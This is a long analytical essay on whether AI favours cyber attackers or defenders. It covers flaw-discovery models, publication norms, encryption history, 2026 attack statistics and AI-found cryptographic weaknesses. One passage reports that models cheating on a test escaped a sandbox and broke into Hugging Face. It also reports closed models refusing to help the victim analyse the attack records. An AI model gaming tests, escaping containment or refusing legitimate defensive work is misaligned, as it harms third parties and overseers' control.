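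The Normandy landings of 1944 had some of the same features. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so German troops had to cover many beaches. Congestion at Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were already close to the most troops they could usefully land there. If both sides had had far larger forces, Germany could have defended every plausible beach more easily.

Their second model is about software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and that the program's developers and users do not. Both sides search for flaws, and the attacker acquires a zero-day whenever it finds one that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero-days is

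A × (N − D) / N

until one side has found everything. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 again when each finds nine. When both find all ten, the attacker has none.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, this holds when both sides search only a little, but when both search thoroughly, they mostly find the same flaws, and the defender repairs them.

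The pattern in which growing investment by both sides eventually favours defenders depends on defenders being able to cover every route of attack, and on full coverage stopping the attack. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of working, and every missile that gets past hits. On average, two missiles out of ten would hit, and twenty out of a hundred. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing, terrorism and attacks with pathogens for later work, so their result doesn't show that more AI on both sides would eventually favour defenders in biology.

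### A worked example with ten flaws

A variation on the software model gives the chance that an attack succeeds. In one example, a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each has the same probability p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed.

If an attacker and a defender each have an independent chance p of finding any given flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that this happens at least once among ten flaws is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

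| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

The middle column shows the average predicted by Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and the last column converts it to the chance of at least one success. If better tools take both sides from finding 10 percent of the flaws to finding half, the program becomes more dangerous to use. When both sides find 90 percent, the risk returns to its starting level, and it becomes low only when the defender finds nearly all the flaws. An early rise in successful attacks therefore wouldn't prove that AI favours attackers in the long run, since defenders could still win eventually after several bad years.

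The risk depends heavily on the size of the program. With a thousand flaws instead of ten, an attacker would almost certainly succeed even if both sides found 99 percent of them. To bring the risk back below 10 percent, both sides would have to find about 99.99 percent.

The example also assumes that every repair reaches every user at once. Suppose each side finds 99 percent of the ten flaws, but a hospital fails to install one repair in ten. The chance of a successful attack on that hospital is then about 68 percent instead of 9 percent. An attacker with a good tool can exploit old flaws in neglected systems without discovering new ones.

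The number of flaws stays constant in the example, whereas real developers introduce new ones as they add code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to favour defence decisively only if defenders find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. They add that defenders could benefit sooner if both sides use similar tools, because both will then tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about.

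The calculation also assumes that attackers and defenders are equally skilled, which access policy can change. If defenders get a new model first and find 90 percent of the ten flaws while attackers still find half, the chance of a successful attack falls from 94 percent to about 40 percent. If attackers have the better tool instead, the chance rises to more than 99 percent. A head start for defenders is therefore valuable even when both sides will eventually have the same model.

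### When publishing knowledge helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research would help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. OpenAI had recently delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared a flood of fake reviews, comments and news. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers usually warn a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

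OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that OpenAI's delay was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers often keep a software flaw private for only about a month. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code on the theory that defenders need to study an attack to stop it.

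Whether publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. The most capable attackers gain little because they can make the discovery themselves, and the least capable cannot apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe say that the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Within that zone, a new scientific idea is useful to experts, working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model.

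Defenders also gain less from publication if they already know about the danger, but their gain depends mainly on whether anyone can produce a fix and get people to adopt it. For software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet.

In other fields, published research can be less useful to defenders. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan threaten each other's cities, but it would not have helped anyone build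 a bomb shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to these cases than to software, because people can use it to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but using it widely could require monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Detection can also help the attacker. When Grover's makers discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

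In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only the effects on security. Open research also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, so it could still be worthwhile even when it helps attackers somewhat more than defenders.

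Andreessen's argument that security needs open source is strongest when people use AI to find mistakes in software, and much weaker for voice fraud or pathogens.

Shevlane and Dafoe's treatment of rival publishers is more open to dispute. Researchers often say that holding back is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise everyone could use the same excuse and nobody would hold back. But a rule for the whole field achieves little if important members ignore it. A company that knows a foreign competitor will release an equally capable model next month adds little risk by publishing first. The excuse is much less convincing when the competitor is a year behind, or when the company is only guessing.

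### A defender's lead as abilities spread

Even if no developer published its weights, dangerous abilities would spread as training became cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier as an example. Training it to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and algorithms more efficient.

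Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and the developers who already spend the most can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The largest developers are therefore likely to be the first to train a model with a dangerous ability, and they will usually have better models by the time smaller groups catch up.

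Society can use the time in between to prepare. Leading developers could help repair widely used software. Governments could require those developers to test for dangerous abilities and report what they find, or could tighten controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

In some fields, having a better model than the attacker isn't enough to protect a defender. A weaker model might help somebody design a toxin for which even the best model cannot find a cure. Pilz and colleagues also warn about performance ceilings. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on the task now gains almost nothing, and anyone can match the leader. A rich defender could still run many more copies of its model than an attacker, which would help with searching software for flaws but not with curing the toxin if no model can find a cure.

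Defenders' lead also depends on who the attacker is, since a hostile government can train models much closer to the best ones than an individual can. Defenders may need legal permission too, for example to give an AI system access to a company's sensitive networks or to read people's messages to protect them from manipulation.

Publishing the weights of a leading model ends its developer's lead immediately, because everyone then has the same model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to share the weights of advanced models only with responsible researchers. Supporters of open release can object that a lead protects only the people the leader helps. A volunteer who maintains an important program gains nothing from a powerful model that a company keeps to itself, and companies may not build defences for others unless a government pays them to. A delay before release therefore protects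 more people if maintainers and hospitals can use the model in the meantime.

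## Computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same AI

The case for wide access is strongest in computer security, because people have to find a flaw in a program before they can either repair or exploit it. Supporters' favourite precedent is the dispute over encryption in the 1990s. At the start of that decade, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department.

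Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys a spy may have to try but hardly slows the user down. Americans could use keys of any length at home, but companies could generally get permission to export only weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used eight days of spare computer time to find the key protecting a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Finding a 128-bit key, the length used in the American version, would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

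Officials feared that spies, terrorists and drug dealers would use strong encryption to talk in secret. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them using keys the government held. Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could get around the police's access, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

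By then, encryption software was already getting past the export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charges. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, and the government did not stop people from taking the book abroad. In 1999 a panel of appeals court judges held that the controls on encryption code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before a new ruling. Companies could then export most strong encryption after a single review.

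People cite this as a success because so much now depends on strong encryption. Banks, shops and hospitals use it to send private data over the internet, and billions of people use it in messaging apps. Police still complain that they cannot read some suspects' messages, but they kept solving crimes by other means. The controls did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which put visitors' connections at risk 15 years after the rules changed.

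Encryption is an unusually favourable case for wide access, though, because it protects its user and gives little help to anyone trying to break in. Ransomware gangs do encrypt their victims' files and charge for the key, but an AI model that finds flaws is far more evenly useful to attackers and defenders. The history of encryption is good evidence for spreading tools that mostly protect people, but weaker evidence for spreading one that can also be used to attack them.

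### One patch protects many people, if they install it

The people who write a program can search it for flaws before anybody else has a copy. They have the source code and can run an AI model on every change, so some flaws will never reach a customer. Once they release a patch, everyone who installs it is permanently safe from that flaw, and attackers have to find another. A search that costs a software company $100,000 could protect a hundred million customers for a tenth of a cent each. Defenders also control the systems that attackers are trying to enter, so they can watch their own networks, add further barriers behind the first and keep backups.

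An attacker, however, needs only one flaw that the defender missed or never repaired, and can choose the victim and the moment. Attackers can also learn from a patch that older copies of the program have a weakness. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours after someone published a demonstration of it, and another that they exploited within 36 hours. An organisation that installs updates once a month would, on average, leave a new flaw open for about two weeks.

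Some systems never get the patch. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner or a factory controller may have stopped supporting it, and the owner may be unable to afford a replacement. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap" when he launched its annual review in November 2026. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the review found that even hackers linked to governments often used flaws that already had a patch.

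Lohn collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, and that computer security was too varied for a single answer. Counting arguments therefore cannot settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and asking which steps it makes easier is more useful. AI makes it easier for both sides to find flaws. It also makes repairs easier to write, but somebody still has to check them. Thousands of organisations then have to install them on machines that they cannot easily switch off, a step that has no equivalent for attackers.

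### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, developed this point in September 2026. He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while "all defensive problems are political problems" (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Chismon argues that automated tools work best when they get clear feedback on whether they have succeeded. An attacker's AI gets that feedback because it either gets into the system or doesn't, but a defender's AI rarely does. If nothing bad happens after the defender's AI tightens a network's rules, the change may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

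The other part is that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that people are using. A faulty patch can cut off staff who work from home, and a badly chosen rule can stop a company from taking orders. Chismon wrote that a botched defence that shuts down a company's computers would look to some of its directors much like an attack, except that they cannot complain to an attacker. A human therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the defence to human speed.

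This argument is strong for defending a live network but much weaker for repairing a program before release. A software company can test a patch on a copy of the program and tell fairly clearly whether the flaw is gone. Chismon's two difficulties apply again when the patch reaches a hospital that cannot be sure the patched program will work with its other equipment. AI should therefore help software makers sooner than the organisations that use their products.

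Chismon still recommended that defenders use AI, starting with low-risk work such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Before automating anything else, he advised, they should consider how many systems an action would affect, how important those systems are, how predictable the result is and whether they could reverse it. Two months later the NCSC's annual review was more hopeful. It stated that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the systems and can monitor and change them, though it warned that this advantage "is not a given". The two views are compatible if Chismon was describing the next few years and the review was describing what defenders could achieve with enough money and discipline.

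### From Mythos Preview to the quiet summer

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had a comparable tool. The model could find and exploit flaws in almost every program that Anthropic tried it on, including several widely used encryption libraries.

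A restricted release of this kind tests the idea, from the ten-flaw example, that defenders gain a lot by getting the better tool first. But the chosen companies can repair only their own products and the shared software they work on. A regional hospital benefits when it installs their patches but gets no help with its own forgotten accounts and badly configured servers. People can also handle only a limited number of repairs, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that models were finding flaws faster than the usual human procedures could check and fix them.

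That same month an accident gave both sides of the access dispute new arguments. OpenAI was testing some of its models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. While trying to cheat on the test, the models got out, used a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, the commercial closed models it turned to refused for security reasons. The company instead used an open-weight model, reportedly a Chinese one, that it could run on its own computers.

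Nvidia used the incident to argue for open models. It wrote that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most", and it launched an alliance of companies to promote open models as "defensive assets". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve, because nobody can revoke or update released copies. Axios pointed out that both companies have a financial interest in the debate. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

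The refusals were a failure of closed models. Records of an attack look much like an attacker's notes, so a cautious model may refuse to help the victim as well as the attacker. A developer could reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance, as some now do, but a company under attack might not have applied, and the developer could still wrongly refuse it. A model on the company's own computers avoids that risk. But Hugging Face only needed a model good enough to read the records, which did not require the most capable one in the world. Its experience supports keeping competent open models available more than it supports publishing the weights of every new leading model.

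The breach also weakens the argument that closed models are safe because their developers control them. OpenAI could have stopped the models that broke in at any time, and it admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Models that act in ways nobody asked for are a separate problem, whoever has access to them.

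In a letter also published in August, AI companies predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead. They urged organisations to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up over years. There was some evidence of such a window. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and Martin reported in late September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Horne later said that the team behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

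One would expect this pattern if defenders had the better tools and were using them, but it could also arise because criminals needed a few months to learn the new methods, or because victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. A record number of patches is good news if developers are working through a fixed stock of old mistakes, but less good if they are adding new ones just as fast.

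### The rise in attacks that autumn

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had broken into organisations in several industries by using AI agents with software written for security testing. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these programs, and that program was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission in October.

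*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were running this software on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models, using access bought from illegal resellers. Some criminals had therefore gained access to both open and closed models. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC had expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

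The agency's description of the attacks is more encouraging than the headline. None of the weaknesses was new, and the AI tools gave attackers no ability they could not already get. The tools were quicker, cheaper and more thorough than a person, so they could find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Their activity was also conspicuous enough for defenders to spot easily, although future versions may be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

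If that is right, the added risk from these models comes from more attacks rather than more capable ones. This is still a serious harm, because small firms with weak security used to be fairly safe when few attackers had time to target them. Those firms are now more likely to be attacked, even though their security is no worse than before.

Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report personal data leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. In October, the commission published preliminary counts for the first time.

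| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Fewer than 200 a month | Fewer than 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported 2,094 incidents between April and 16 October, against 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. Leaks exposed about 260 million personal records, which is roughly twice Japan's population because many people were victims more than once. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) noted that the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher.

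The Japanese figures show a surge in break-ins much more clearly than they show its cause. *Double Trouble* reported that many of the attacks "are thought to be" the work of people using AI, but gave no number. A number is hard to get because, according to Sophos, victims can seldom tell from their own records whether an attacker used AI. The true share is therefore probably larger than any security company can prove. The count also rises when one break-in affects many firms. On 13 November attackers got into KARTE, a service that Japanese businesses use to send information to customers, and about 2,200 companies lost data. According to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), MM Research Institute, a private firm that keeps its own count, found 237 data breaches in Japan that month. Of these, 52 came through outside services of this kind, up from fewer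 than ten a month until the summer.

When thousands of firms rely on the same supplier, they are all protected if it repairs a flaw and all exposed if it misses one. Defenders with limited time should look at such suppliers first, as attackers presumably do.

The British and Japanese reports also seem to conflict with Horne's annual review, which on 3 November still identified no rise in attacks matching the number of newly discovered flaws. The reports and the review may have counted different things. The autumn attackers used AI to find old mistakes that victims had never corrected, so their success does not show that the newly patched flaws led to break-ins.

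Attackers' tools are likely to improve. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had not planted a flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the agency's advice to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Few hospitals or town councils can patch that quickly without trusting automatic updates, the kind of automation Chismon thought defenders had good reason to fear.

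### When the mathematics weakens

A software flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, and a patch removes it. Encryption was supposed to be sturdier because it rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People trust them because experts have tried and failed for years to solve them, and AI can now make many more attempts.

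HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Computers use signatures to check that a software update came from its maker, so patching depends on them. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures in use today. By 2026 it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard.

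Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find a better attack on HAWK. It worked mostly on its own, under a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the original security, but it would also have removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency.

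Nobody was using HAWK yet, so nobody lost any data. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought that HAWK was now very unlikely to become a standard, but that the timing was nearly ideal. The world is replacing its older encryption with post-quantum methods, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and a weak candidate does much less damage if it is found before a billion devices depend on it. Green also noted in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, and too few people have studied many of these problems for anyone to be sure that no similar attacks remain.

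Green expects symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, to hold up well because their designers scramble data in ways that are hard to untangle. Public-key methods, which let strangers communicate without first sharing a secret, need a tidy mathematical structure, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Mythos Preview's other main result fits this expectation. It sped up the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the standard symmetric cipher, but the attack is still far too slow to run and doesn't affect the full cipher.

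On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the findings did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them and declined to publish their methods.

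They also did not name the methods affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that outsiders could not tell whether the discoveries slightly weakened a standard or broke it completely, and that alarming rumours had spread in the absence of details. The government's warnings on 2 December had differed in tone. The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

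Withholding the details makes sense here because the repair is slow. Replacing an encryption method means changing it on both ends of every connection, including in devices that nobody has updated for years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than almost anyone, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems. No patch can protect messages that somebody has already copied and kept. If the encryption fails in 2030, a spy can read medical records or diplomatic cables intercepted in 2026.

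Secrecy also has drawbacks that the campaigners of the 1990s would recognise. A bank that doesn't know which method is weak cannot decide which systems to replace first. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that everyone else is slow to repair. The secret also may not last, since two companies found such weaknesses separately within months. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in arguing against slowing cryptographic research, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". The delay should therefore be short, and defenders should use it to repair their systems.

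The replacement may not be perfectly secure either. In separate papers, Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods that organisations are now adopting, including ML-KEM. Johnson reported that these weaknesses were not serious enough to stop anyone using the methods, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. Moving to them is still sensible, but it would be wise to build systems that let engineers replace one method with another without rebuilding everything.

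### Who has the advantage now, and who may have it later

At the end of 2026, the evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage over organisations that are slow to maintain their systems, which make up a large share of all organisations. AI has made it easy to search many systems at once for neglected weaknesses, but not yet easy to fix them. Companies that write major software are in a much better position. They have the strongest models and are fixing flaws at a record pace, and nobody has shown that attackers are overtaking them.

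Over the long run, defenders will probably have the advantage where developers maintain the software and users receive updates automatically, as with phones and web browsers. Developers can search every new version for flaws before release with tools at least as good as an attacker's, so fewer flaws should reach the public each year. Defenders would lose this advantage if AI-written code added flaws faster than AI could find them, or if attackers regularly had better models than developers. Old equipment that nobody can update will stay vulnerable until its owners disconnect or replace it.

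Wide access helps with only part of this. Having more people search for flaws is useful when someone has time to repair what they report, but much less useful when maintainers already have more reports than they can read. The British government is also working on the later steps. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents, and it plans to consult on making technology companies liable for break-ins that their insecure products cause. Liability would give manufacturers a reason, which AI models can't provide, to keep repairing old products.

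## The claim that offence could never be more powerful than defence

In software, good maintenance can give defenders the advantage. Some supporters of wide access think this holds for AI in general, so that defence will come out ahead if enough people have the technology. If attackers could never gain the advantage, nobody would need to withhold any model. But people who talk this way may be making any of four different claims:

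- Attack can never beat defence, in any field.
- Attackers may do well for a while, but defenders win in the long run.
- Well-meaning people will always have more resources than malicious ones, and will therefore win.
- New technology has rarely changed the balance between attack and defence, so AI probably won't either.

### What Zuckerberg, LeCun and Deutsch have claimed

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg bases his case for wide access on thought experiments about superintelligence. He argues that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a person with the only superintelligence for computer security could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair every system, making computers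 safer than they are today.

Zuckerberg therefore believes that attackers can win. He expects them to win easily if they alone have the technology, and defenders to win if everyone has it. But a developer could instead give the model to the people who maintain important software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and they could repair systems that everyone uses. The thought experiment is a good argument against giving one person a monopoly, but it doesn't show that giving a model to everyone is better than giving it to many defenders.

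The lawyer example has the same weakness as the example in Dean's essay on AI and guns, because a court hears both sides before anything happens, whereas a cyberattack usually comes without warning.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer to saying that defence always wins. He told TIME in January 2024 that he favoured opening up AI as widely as possible to speed up progress "so that the bad guys always trail behind". He said that if somebody built an AI to dominate other people, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, and he compared these to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons. When asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

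LeCun is confident mainly because he thinks well-meaning people have more resources than malicious people, and so will have more powerful AI. Before a public debate on AI risk, he told Rudyard Griffiths (2023) that well-meaning people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". He gave the example of social networks, which already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda.

An earlier comment by LeCun, quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, supports the opposite conclusion. LeCun argued that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could stop it with a narrow AI designed only to destroy it. With equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because it could devote everything to that goal, while the general AI would have to use some of its resources to take over the world. LeCun meant this to be reassuring, but in his example the attacker beats the defender. A criminal who only looks for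 ways into a hospital's computers has the same advantage over the hospital, which also has to treat patients.

The physicist David Deutsch has a more general reason for optimism. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker in 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker summarised Deutsch as believing that people with the right knowledge can solve any problem, unless the solution would break the laws of nature. Deutsch didn't promise that defenders will always find an answer, though someone could easily read his view that way.

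Deutsch said that nuclear weapons in the hands of countries like the United States make it pointless for another state to attack them with biological weapons, because they would respond with nuclear ones. That leaves "decades of leeway" to deal with hostile states. He added that a bomb costs a much smaller share of a country's wealth today than it did in 1944, that this share will keep falling, and that humanity is doomed unless it eventually finds a way to spread the values of the Enlightenment to hostile actors. His argument relies on deterrence and a temporary lead, and he doesn't claim that anyone can block the weapons. Pinker said that nobody knows whether well-meaning people would outsmart somebody who used AI to engineer a virus.

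### When greater numbers help

An example shows what LeCun's argument about resources requires. Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers, a ratio of 99 to 1, have equally good AI, and there are 1,000 targets, such as companies or power stations. The side with more people working on a target wins there.

If the defenders spread out evenly, each target gets 9.9 of them. The 100 attackers can all choose the same target and outnumber its defenders by about ten to one. They could also split into ten groups of ten and take ten targets at once. To hold every target against all 100 attackers, the defenders would need more than 100 people at each, or more than 100,000 in total. In general, defenders who guard targets separately are safe everywhere only if

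D / A > T

where D is the number of defenders, A the number of attackers and T the number of targets. With a thousand targets, even a majority of 99 to 1 falls far short.

The result changes if one defence can cover every target, as a software patch can. All 9,900 defenders then face the 100 attackers wherever they attack. Only some of the defenders need to work on the shared defence.

| How the 9,900 defenders work | Defence at the target under attack | Result against 100 attackers |
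|---|---|---|
| All guard separate targets | 9.9 | Attackers win |
| 91 build shared protection and 9,809 guard separate targets | 100.8 | Defenders win narrowly |
| All build shared protection | 9,900 | Defenders win easily |

Moving fewer than one in a hundred defenders to shared work is enough to protect all 1,000 targets. Whether protection can be shared therefore matters most, and this differs between fields. Copying a patch takes almost no effort, a vaccine has to be given to each person, and a guard can protect only one building at a time. Shared protection also fails wherever people don't adopt it. If 50 of the 1,000 companies never install the patch, each of them still has only its own 9.8 defenders, and the attackers will target those companies.

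Defenders can also win by moving to whichever target is attacked. A town doesn't keep firefighters in every house, because fires grow slowly enough for a few crews to drive to them. If the 9,900 defenders could reach a target before the attackers finished, they wouldn't need to guard it in advance. AI may shorten the time available, since an automated attack can be over before anyone notices it.

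The example also overstates the defenders' advantage, because it assumes that all well-meaning people spend their time on defence. Most people who get a powerful model will use it for other things, such as writing reports or running a shop. If only 1 percent of the 9,900 work on security, 99 defenders would face 100 full-time attackers. Zuckerberg expects people to use most of their AI for invention, which would help the economy but leave less AI for defence.

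Zuckerberg's version of the argument is about computing power. He writes that law enforcement and the military have more weapons than criminals, and that "defenders will also have more compute", so they can get more intelligence out of the same models. But in the same essay he says an AI that improved itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Suppose defenders have 99 percent of the world's computing power and an attacker has 1 percent. If only the attacker makes this improvement, its 1 percent can do as much as 100 percent could before, slightly more than the defenders' 99 percent. Zuckerberg acknowledges this danger and wants several companies and their customers to keep enough computing power to prevent it.

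He also writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". A society has to arrange that advantage, and giving everyone the same model doesn't create it. Meta's essay proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. It adds that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than anyone else. These proposals are sensible, but they give some users better access than others. The argument from resources therefore supports a lead for defenders at least as strongly as it supports access for everyone.

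### What the past shows about new technology

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, bases the argument on history rather than resources. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's population killed in war rose and fell sharply but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok argues that if new weapons often gave attackers a large and lasting advantage, the effect should be visible in these death rates.

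Cheaper technology doesn't seem to have given attackers a decisive advantage in computing or biology. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers haven't taken over the internet, and defenders haven't eliminated them. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also leaves the people who use it more vulnerable. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

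Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* offers four objections. The most basic is that war deaths don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Wars can be longer and bloodier when defence is strong, as the First World War was. O'Keefe thinks that changes in territory are a better measure, and that they suggest a long-run trend towards conquest. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent.

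O'Keefe also points out that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Stronger states have destroyed many societies, and the conquerors' later need to defend themselves did not help the victims. He is mainly worried about an AI that turns against humanity, and he doubts that such an AI would have to defend itself against its own weapons. It wouldn't need breathable air, for example. This objection applies less to human criminals, who would usually be vulnerable to whatever they released, although someone who intends to die might not care.

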